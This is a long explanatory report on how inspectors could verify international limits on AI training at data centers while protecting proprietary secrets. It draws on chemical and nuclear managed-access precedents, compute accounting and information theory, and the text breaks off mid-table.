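# What Inspectors Would Need to See at AI Data Centers, and What Could Be Shielded

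## What an AI facility contains and why inspection is hard

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the processors on which companies and governments train and run AI models. If states agreed to limit AI development, inspectors would have to do much of their checking there, because processors are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that being physical makes processors easier to put under verifiable controls than data and algorithms, the other crucial inputs to AI.

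The same buildings hold some of the most valuable secrets in industry. An inspector needs treaty-relevant information, meaning facts that show whether a party keeps a given rule. The inspected party has a legitimate interest in protecting proprietary information, such as finished models, code, data and training methods. A single record often contains both kinds of information. Arms control negotiators faced this conflict long ago and developed managed access, which lets the inspected party restrict what inspectors see if it shows compliance by other means. As of December 2026, no treaty applies managed access to AI. Most designs for doing so are proposals, and most of the experiments behind them are small.

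### Weights, training, inference and FLOP

A large AI model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by, and they determine how it behaves. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, so someone could copy the entire model onto a drive that fits in a pocket.

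Training is the computation that sets the weights, which start out random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the network produces its output one token at a time.

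In practice, training and inference overlap. Many developers add a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favor the kind that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computing in that stage. So an inspector cannot rule out training on the sole evidence that a cluster is generating text.

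A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Analysts measure the size of a training run by counting them. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.) For a model that uses all its weights on every token, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Two of the six operations go into the prediction and about four into working out the correction. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would need about a million days. Ten thousand such chips would need a little over 100 days, and 100,000 would need about ten if they kept the same efficiency. An inspector who knows the number of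 chips and their speed can therefore calculate the most training that could have happened in a given period. The actual amount may be lower, because the chips may have spent time on inference or stood idle.

### From chip to cluster

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, typically a graphics processing unit (GPU) with fast memory right beside it. Current chips each draw around a kilowatt. Manufacturers commonly put eight in a server, along with ordinary processors and network cards, and link the eight by short, very fast connections. Servers are mounted in racks, which are cabinets with shared power and cooling. Some newer designs link 72 chips within a rack as tightly as the eight in an older server. A group of racks around a common set of network switches makes a pod, although companies define pods differently. Further switches join the pods into a cluster, where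 one job can run across tens of thousands of chips.

Cluster topology is the pattern of this wiring and the bandwidth of each link. It matters to an inspector because chips that train one large model together normally exchange results at every step, whereas inference can run on many small groups of chips with little traffic between them. It is less certain how much distance between chips limits training. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a training run over several data centers far apart with little loss of efficiency. If they can, inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

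An AI data center also contains the equipment that powers and cools its chips. A hundred thousand chips at a kilowatt each draw 100 megawatts, not counting the other server parts, the network or the cooling. A site of that size usually has its own substation, transformers, batteries, backup generators and extensive pumping equipment to remove heat. Sensors throughout the chips, servers and power system produce telemetry, a stream of readings such as power, temperature and utilization, which operators use to find faults.

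Storage servers hold the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals so that training can resume after a crash. A thief would look here first, though the weights are also in the chips' memory whenever a model trains or runs. The last component is the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. It keeps job scheduling records, which list which job ran on which chips, when, for how long and for whom.

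### Who holds which secret

Five kinds of party have something to lose if an outsider walks through such a building with a free hand.

| Holder | What it wants to keep secret | Where an inspector might come across it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chip designs, built-in software and the cryptographic keys that protect it | Chips and server boards |
| Data center operator | Network and cooling design, spare capacity, prices, customer list | Data hall, power plant, job scheduling records |
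| Model developer | Weights, code, training data and methods, the size and timing of coming models | Storage, chip memory, network traffic, job scheduling records |
| Customer | Questions put to a model and its answers, business data, scale of use | Storage, network traffic, job scheduling records |
| State | Military and intelligence uses, physical weak points of the site | Potentially any of these |

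One company may fill several of these roles, such as a developer that designs its own chips and runs its own data centers. Another developer may rent everything from a cloud company. Renting complicates consent to an inspection, because the operator controls access to the building and its logs, but much of what an inspector could learn there belongs to someone else. For example, job scheduling records might show that one account held 20,000 chips for three months. That record would be among the most useful in the building for an inspector checking a limit on training, but it would also strongly suggest to a competitor that the customer has a large new model on the way, and roughly when to expect it.

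Government secrets may be stored or processed on the same hardware as other users' secrets. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties might have to govern even those uses in detail. A company can accept some commercial risk in exchange for a license or access to a market, but a ministry of defense has much less reason to make that trade.

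### Hidden training and theft

The inspecting party fears an undeclared training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, divides the inspector's task into declared and undeclared uses of computing. For declared uses, the inspector checks that the models and outputs were produced as the inspected party claims and have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared uses, the inspector has to establish that the reported work accounts for the capacity of every known data center and that no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips exist.

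The undeclared part is harder because it requires proving an absence. A developer can show that a certain run took place by producing its records, but to show that no other run took place, it has to account for all the time of all its chips. Satellite images and intelligence work can reveal another state's activity in broad outline, such as its investment in computing and power, but Harack and colleagues judge that other states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of its computations. They conclude that verification needs the active cooperation of the inspected party. Technical papers call the inspected party the prover and the inspecting party the verifier. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state would be both.

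The danger for the inspected party is theft. Unlike an inspector who measures a missile, one who visits an AI facility could leave with the asset, by copying a file of weights or by understanding a new training method and remembering it. American officials already regard such theft as a problem. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. In November 2026 the United States and nine partner countries signed a declaration that, according to VOA (2026), commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

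China would have its own reasons to keep American inspectors out. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, noted scrutiny over alleged smuggling of such chips into the country. An inventory of a Chinese data hall, the least intrusive item an inspector could request, might therefore also serve as evidence in an export-control case. Whether a chip count is sensitive depends on who receives it and what other disputes they have.

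Strong intelligence services make both fears worse. The inspected party has to consider that inspectors or their instruments may also serve a spy agency, and the inspecting party has to consider that a government may have helped the facility's owner prepare for the visit. Deliberate deception makes any monitoring method less accurate. A scheme for rival states therefore has to protect models, data and code from unauthorized access and also work against a state determined to conceal a violation, two requirements that Baker and colleagues list together. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between openness and protection the transparency-security tradeoff.

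They rate rules on data center computations as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This is an expert judgment about equipment that mostly does not exist yet, and the five years begin only when somebody starts the effort. Baker and colleagues reach the compatible view that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, devices on network links and interviews with staff. They think the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but they expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially.

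### Where US–China talks stand in December 2026

Any agreement of this kind would accomplish little without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on November 19.

The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The governments announced a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times found that the Chinese and American statements described these outcomes in similar terms, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". In mid-November VOA, relaying Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet operational and that communication still relied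 largely on direct contact between senior officials. The channel's scope was also unclear. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text defined an "incident" and whether a stolen model would count as one.

The US and China sent mixed signals on AI before and during the Shenzhen meeting. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI in a speech at the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Back in Washington on November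 20, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had given details of their content, timing or application.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account of the result, saying in an interview that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious and mentioned no specific limits on military systems (volny.centrum.cz, a Czech portal, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

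The published accounts of the two summits include no provision for inspections. An incident channel depends on what each side chooses to tell the other. The military understanding concerns decisions in a chain of command, which a visit to a data center would not reveal. Harack and colleagues expect the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work. The closest item to inspection is an exchange of practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, which Bessent said he expected before Shenzhen. Shared tests could help inspectors later, but exchanging methods gives neither country access to the other's models.

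Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

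## How managed access works in chemical and nuclear inspections

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have to enter sites that hold many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. A pesticide or medicine plant can contain much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents, and its recipes may be worth more than the equipment. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, this inspection can take place at any facility on the suspected state's territory, declared or undeclared.

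Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets the rules for challenge inspections (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take measures to protect national security, but it may not use these exceptions to conceal a violation. Within those limits, the state and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors see and do.

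### Techniques in chemical inspections

Before the inspectors go in, site staff brief them and may point out equipment, documents and areas that they consider sensitive and unrelated to the visit. The staff can then remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and switch off data readouts. These measures hide little that inspectors need to see, because a nerve agent production line would still be visible with the laboratory notebooks locked away.

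Chemical samples are a bigger risk to the plant because a full analysis lists every compound in a sample, which might let a competitor work out a manufacturing process. Part X therefore lets the inspected state restrict the analysis to checking whether chemicals on the convention's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. Inspectors can then check for a nerve agent without learning about a new drug in the same sample.

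On a large site, the inspected state can offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building, to enter. If inspectors may pick ten of a site's 50 buildings and one contains banned equipment, they have a 20 percent chance of entering it. If five do, the chance of entering at least one is about 69 percent. The method is therefore much better at detecting activity spread across many buildings or rooms than activity hidden in a single room. In exceptional cases, the state may also admit only individual inspectors to part of the site, which limits how many people see a secret but leaves the rest of the team dependent on one colleague's account.

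An inspected state that covers an object or closes a room must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room has no part in the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. An inspector who wants to know whether a covered machine is a chemical reactor may need to see only its shape and pipe connections. Because the rule requires only effort, a state can comply and still leave the inspectors unconvinced.

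Part X also limits the inspectors. They should start with the least intrusive procedure they find acceptable and go further only as necessary. They may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. (The convention has separate rules for storing and sharing confidential data.)

There is little evidence of how well managed access would work in a real dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. In 1993, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment expected an unavoidable tradeoff between gathering enough information to verify compliance and protecting trade secrets, but thought companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance.

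### Article 7 of the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency access to more places and information. Under Article 7 of the protocol, the agency arranges managed access when a state asks for it, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

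Article 7 names the interests that a state may protect, including commercial secrets and information that would help others build nuclear weapons. It does not list techniques, such as shrouding equipment or logging off computers, but leaves them to negotiation. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) advises plant operators to state in advance which access they want to manage and why.

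Under Article 7, managed access also may not prevent the agency from doing what it must to give credible assurance that a site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This protects the inspectors' ability to reach a conclusion, whereas the chemical rules require an effort from the inspected state. If an operator conceals so much that inspectors cannot reach a conclusion, Durst and colleagues note, the matter could go to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

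### Centrifuge plants

Managed access was harder to apply to uranium enrichment than to any ordinary chemical plant, because the centrifuges whose design was secret were also the machines that concerned inspectors. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically need around 90 percent. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 percent or above as highly enriched uranium (HEU). A gas centrifuge slightly separates the isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast rotor. Operators pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade, which repeats the separation until the gas reaches the enrichment level they want.

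A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel could also make highly enriched uranium (HEU). According to Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, inspectors aim to detect within one month the production of HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. But an inspector who studied the centrifuge rotors closely enough to copy them could give another country the means to make weapons material. Using British, American and German government papers, Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, above all over access to sensitive areas, delayed a model inspection approach for more than a decade.

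The project in Walker's title began in November 1980 and brought together six holders of centrifuge technology with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. An American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), shows how finely the participants could grade access. Working from the design of a planned plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, the team considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations, purposes and working arrangements, and reduced them to ten candidate strategies. In the most intrusive, inspectors would carry radiation detectors among the centrifuges. Others would place detectors on the overhead cranes, on the roof or behind ports in the outside wall. In the least intrusive, plant employees would install or carry sealed instruments while the inspectors checked the results from elsewhere.

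Gordon and colleagues concluded that the cascade floor offered the most useful information but also exposed the most technology. They rejected the idea of having an employee carry a camera for the inspectors, because the plant would control both the camera and the route. They stressed that nobody had yet established whether any of the ten strategies would work.

After two and a half years, the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, in which inspectors enter the cascade hall only a few times a year, on dates the operator cannot predict. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that the participants considered this the best solution for commercial plants in states party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rare visits limit what inspectors can learn about the technology, and random dates keep the operator from planning around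 the visits. Durst and colleagues put the usual number at 4 to 14 visits a year, with entry typically within two hours of the request.

Their guide also describes what inspectors may see.

| Part of the cascade hall | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|
| Hall as a whole | Walk it from end to end and look for unreported equipment that feeds in or withdraws uranium |
| Pipes that connect the cascades | Trace them by eye and measure the enrichment of the gas inside with radiation detectors |
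| Surfaces | Wipe them and send the cloths to a laboratory |
| Gas in the cascade | Take samples in principle, although operators seldom allow it |
| Reference photographs | Compare them with the hall, then return them to a cabinet at the plant under joint seal |
| Process instrument displays | Read only what the state has agreed to share; the plant may cover the rest |
| Rotors, bearings and other internal parts | Nothing; the casings stay closed |

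Inspectors can detect HEU without opening a centrifuge casing or learning how the rotor stays balanced at high speed, because the evidence is in the uranium and the pipes. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector outside a pipe can indicate how enriched the gas is. Some installed monitors show only "go" or "no go". Uranium processing also leaves microscopic particles on surfaces. Inspectors can collect these with wipes, and a laboratory can measure their enrichment. Comparing the piping with the old photographs may show that someone has linked cascades to reach a higher enrichment level.

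Designers can make sensitive parts of a plant easier to shield by planning for inspections before construction starts. Durst and colleagues recommend visible, color-coded pipes that inspectors can follow quickly, and a layout that hides sensitive parts from inspectors who arrive on two hours' notice. New instruments can make shielding harder. The IAEA's three-dimensional laser scanner, which checks whether a plant matches its declared design, records so much detail that its images need strict control.

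The approach is weaker against a plant that secretly makes more reactor-grade uranium than it declares. The product has the declared enrichment, so a reading at the pipe looks normal. According to Gordon and colleagues, observing the enrichment process helps detect HEU production but not excess production of low-enriched uranium. To detect the excess, inspectors have to find undeclared cylinders of feed or product. In 2014, Boyer still listed undeclared feed as a gap to close. Visits to a declared hall also cannot reveal a second plant elsewhere.

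### Information barriers

If a future treaty required states to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors would want to know that each object in a container was a real warhead. They could check by measuring its radiation, but that radiation also carries information about the warhead's materials and shape, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

One answer is an information barrier, which takes the secret measurement, analyzes it inside a closed device and displays only a pass or fail. The device may check a few agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a set mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a stored template of a known warhead. According to *Information barriers and authentication*, the device must not release classified information to the inspecting party, and that party must have good reason to believe that the displayed result reflects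 the measurement.

Those requirements conflict. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, uses "authentication" for the procedures that satisfy the inspecting party. Certification is the host's assurance that the equipment is safe and secure to use in its facility. The host has to worry about a hidden recorder if the inspectors supply the electronics, and the inspectors have to worry about a result fixed in advance if the host supplies them. The inspectors could settle many of their doubts by taking the device home and examining it thoroughly, but a device that has measured a warhead may contain secrets, so the host has good reason to keep it.

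Complexity makes this worse, because all but the simplest measurements need a complex processor, and *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* describes checking such equipment as difficult and slow. Each side has to rule out hidden functions in chips and software that the other side, or its suppliers, may have altered. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host provide the hardware that handles secret data and the inspecting party write the program that runs on it. Each side would still have to check the other's part. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) wrote in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that trusted barriers had so far proved difficult to build. Sealed evaluation environments, the proposed counterpart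 for AI models, would face the same problem with far more complicated computers.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and may reduce confidence in the result. They developed an alternative in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

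Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea through a game. Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets, each of which should hold 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both hold 100, he has evidence that the cups matched, but he has learned nothing about the number in them because he already expected 100. If the cups differed, Alice could prepare a matching bucket for each, but she would have to guess how Bob would pair them. Her chance of passing five rounds would be (1/2)⁵, about 3 percent.

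In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam passes through the object and hits a set of detectors behind it. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the count that a genuine warhead would produce there. If N_max is the agreed total, N_ref the count for the genuine reference warhead and N_item the count for the object under inspection, each detector ends with:

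(N_max − N_ref) + N_item

When the two objects match, the preload and the new count add up to N_max at every detector, apart from random noise. For example, if N_max is 1,200 and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for a count of 700 at one detector, the host preloads 500. A matching object adds 700, so the inspector sees about 1,200 there, as at every other detector. This is the same result as if no object had been in the beam, and the noise reveals nothing either. As in the marble game, the inspector assigns the preloaded detectors to the objects at random.

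The number of objects and the quality of the detectors determine how much protection this gives. If there are n objects, including the reference, and a false object passes with probability β when the preload does not match it, a cheating host escapes detection in one round with probability at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n). For ten objects and a β of 0.1, the maximum is 0.19, and further rounds lower it.

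Philippe and colleagues built a small version. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike, so they have no electronics to bug or reprogram. In place of a warhead, they used an arrangement of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes under a hood, which they measured with seven detectors at one beam energy and one viewing angle. They tested one matching arrangement and four altered ones, repeating each measurement ten times. The system could confirm a match without revealing the pattern of the cubes and could detect significant differences.

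Cubes are much simpler than warheads, and a real inspection would need measurements from more angles and at more energies. It would also need at least one reference warhead that the inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps one they pick from a deployed missile. The design stays secret only if the host is honest, because an object that doesn't match the reference leaves traces of its structure in the final count. The inventors think this might deter cheating.

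### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its representative, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not improve the ability to verify compliance. American drug companies had worried that visitors might learn about their microbial strains and production methods.

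Supporters replied that managed access could protect companies, as it did under the chemical convention. A working draft of the protocol's confidentiality article would have required the new inspection body to use the least intrusive means that its task allowed, request only the information it needed, and avoid unrelated data as far as possible. Supporters could also cite trial visits to biological facilities in the 1990s, after which several governments reported that they had protected commercial secrets.

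These were good answers to the complaint about business information, but they did less to answer the complaint about verification. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a dangerous pathogen, and a small seed culture can become a large stock fairly quickly. A pathogen may be there for innocent reasons, since vaccine makers work with pathogens, so inspectors would often have to judge what the staff intended. Stronger tests would bring back the complaint about business information, because a detailed analysis of a company's organism could expose the strain it wanted to protect.

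### Where separation worked

The centrifuge arrangement worked because inspectors can identify HEU by its proportion of uranium-235 without seeing the rotor's design and materials, which are secret. Restricted chemical analysis similarly lets inspectors check for listed chemicals without learning a plant's secret recipe, provided the recipe contains none of those chemicals.

A warhead's signature consists of the properties its owner wants to hide, so inspectors would need an information barrier or a zero-knowledge comparison instead of a cover over the sensitive parts. Biological production often has no clear signature, and better confidentiality rules cannot fix that.

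A limit on the size of AI training runs would resemble the limit on reactor-grade uranium more than the ban on highly enriched uranium. Training runs above and below the limit use the same chips and arithmetic and differ only in the amount of computing.

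## What each kind of AI rule requires an inspector to know

States might agree to limit the size of training runs, how many AI chips a country owns, where it trains models, or which models it puts into service. The rule determines what an inspector needs to see. For example, a record showing that one customer held 20,000 chips for three months is treaty-relevant under a limit on training runs, but an inspector checking a limit on chip ownership would not need it.

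The table takes five possible rules and gives the least an inspector would have to know to judge compliance with each.

| Rule | Least information that settles compliance | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of AI chips | How many chips of each covered type the party has, and that it has no others | Everything the chips do |
| Ceiling on training FLOP | An upper limit on the operations that went into any one model | Weights, code, data, customers, and the exact size of each run |
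| No training at a site that may run inference | That no chip at the site took part in training | Which models ran, for whom, and what they produced |
| Only approved models may run | That every model in use matches one on the approved list | Weights, questions and answers, and how often each model ran |
| Tests before deployment | That the deployed model is the one tested, that it passed, and that the tests came first | Weights, training methods, and answers to individual test questions |

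The cap on chips is the least intrusive of the five because the inspector doesn't need to know what the chips are used for. The parties do have to agree on which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, covers AI chips but leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Leaving them out works for a high cap but would not work for a cap of a few dozen chips, since Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

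A ban on training at an inference site looks almost as simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry questions and answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. An inspector would check the wiring without seeing any code. However, a site that only runs inference can still produce text on which another site trains a model. If the rule also forbids that, the inspector has to learn where the text goes, which exposes much more of the customers' business.

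*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the owner to switch the chips off if inspectors can't get even the minimum information they need. Inspectors or monitoring equipment would then confirm that the chips stay off. This would protect the owner's secrets very well, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

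### Counting the operations in a training run

For a ceiling on training, the inspector needs a number of operations. One way to get it is from the hardware:

operations = chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

A chip's useful operations per second equal its top speed multiplied by its utilization, the share of that speed it achieves in practice. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilization of 40 percent does 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Twice as many chips could finish in 50 days, so an inspector can't work out the size of a run from the number of chips or the length of the run alone.

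The other way is to use the usual estimate of 6 × weights × training tokens. By this formula, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens.

The second formula requires the size of the model and of its training data, which a competitor would probably value more than the hours of chip use that the first requires. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. In one example, it calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a small language model from 370,000 H100 chip-hours and an assumed 50 percent utilization, without using the number of weights or tokens.

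Both methods are approximate. The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a run reported at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have taken 1.04 × 10²⁶. An inspector couldn't tell from that report whether the run stayed under a ceiling of 10²⁶. The number format adds to the uncertainty. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, but chips perform low-precision operations faster. An inspector who doesn't know which format the developer used has to assume the fastest one, which raises the upper end of the estimate.

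The parties also have to define training. For the most capable class of models, the Commission counts the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Safety evaluations do not count, and neither do experiments that improve the model only through what researchers learn from them.

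This definition is sensible for a regulator that can ask a company for documents, but it would be awkward for a foreign inspector, who would have to know the purpose of each large block of computing, including how much went into synthetic data and how much into failed research. A cruder rule could count all of a cluster's computing toward the ceiling. The inspector would then need to know much less about the developer's methods, but the developer would use up its allowance by serving customers and testing for safety.

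The hardware formula can also help rule out hidden work. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center operator who accounts for the declared jobs and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a site with 29,000 chips declares one run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. The site had about 70 million chip-hours available. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the run would use about 56 million of them, leaving 14 million, which is enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if all of that secretly went into the same model, the total would only just reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

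The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming that the declared work ran efficiently, so that a party cannot explain away spare capacity by claiming its software is slow. If the inspector assumes 50 percent in this example, the declared run accounts for only 44 million chip-hours, and 25 million go unexplained. An honest operator with inefficient software would then come under suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, although they acknowledge that this amounts to technology transfer. An inspector could also estimate the number of operations from electricity use, but that estimate would have its own errors.

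### Releasing a verdict and little else

The table's middle column still lists more than an inspector needs. To check compliance with a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, an inspector only needs to know whether a run stayed below it, not by how much.

Information theory gives a precise way to state the aim. Let X be the full state of the facility, including every chip, file and log. The verdict V (comply or violate) depends on X, and so do the secrets S that the inspected party wants to keep. The inspector receives a report R. A good inspection procedure produces a report that meets two conditions:

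1. R determines V.
2. I(S; R | V) is as small as possible.

The expression in the second condition is the conditional mutual information between the secret and the report, given the verdict. It measures how much the report reduces uncertainty about the secret for someone who already knows the verdict. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the value is zero, the report reveals nothing about the secret beyond what the verdict does.

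The verdict itself usually gives something away. Because the report determines the verdict, the total leakage splits into two parts:

I(S; R) = I(S; V) + I(S; R | V)

Suppose a rival believes that a developer's latest training run had one of eight equally likely sizes, four of them below the ceiling. Reporting the exact size gives the rival three bits of information. Reporting only a "pass" leaves four possible sizes, which gives the rival one bit. The inspector needs only that one bit, so the other two don't have to leak. For a rule that bans a particular training method, the unavoidable leakage may include what the developer wants to hide.

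Data privacy researchers have studied the same problem in general form. In *Gaussian Data Privacy Under Linear Function Recoverability* (2023), the holder of private data designs a response that lets another party recover the answer to a question with a set accuracy while keeping the data as private as possible. *List Privacy Under Function Recoverability* (2023) proves, for a related measure of privacy, that the best achievable privacy never rises as the required accuracy rises. In the example with eight sizes, any truthful verdict raises a rival's chance of guessing the right size from one in eight to one in four.

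In theory, the best report contains only the verdict, which makes the second part of the leakage zero. But inspectors have to believe the verdict is based on the facility's true state, and most evidence that would convince them also reveals something about the secrets. Nuclear information barriers have the same problem.

Keeping the report small is a rough safeguard against leaks. Baker and colleagues contrast a one-bit verdict with the terabytes that stealing a large model's weights might require. They warn that reports between those sizes can still be unsafe, because a few kilobytes could hold an algorithm or some of the training data. Several verdicts together can also reveal more than one alone. With three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, the rival in the example could identify the exact size of the run. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often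 inspectors may ask them.

### Four subgoals and six layers

The formal statement takes the state of the facility as known, but an inspector has to establish it. Baker and colleagues split their checks on declared and undeclared computing into four subgoals, for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months:

- **1.A:** The declarations are accurate.
- **1.B:** The declared work follows the rule.
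- **2.A:** Known data centers did no undeclared large-scale work.
- **2.B:** The party has no hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips.

A cap on chips requires only subgoal 2.B. For a limit on training, Baker and colleagues think inspectors could separate AI development from other uses of the chips and then examine only that. For a ban on training at one site, inspectors would have to search the site for undeclared chips, but not the whole country. A rule that only approved models may run requires all four subgoals, because an unapproved model could be running on any large cluster.

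The wording of a rule on pre-deployment testing greatly affects what inspectors must verify. If the rule requires a particular model to pass certain tests, inspectors can confirm that the tests were run on that model and check the results (tasks 1.A and 1.B). If it bans the deployment of any untested model, they must also rule out undeclared deployments everywhere.

A verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation under three subgoals and a 20 percent chance under the fourth, a careful violator will choose a violation that falls under the fourth. Better equipment for examining declared models would help little if the state could easily hide a data center.

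Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover all four subgoals without the other layers.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
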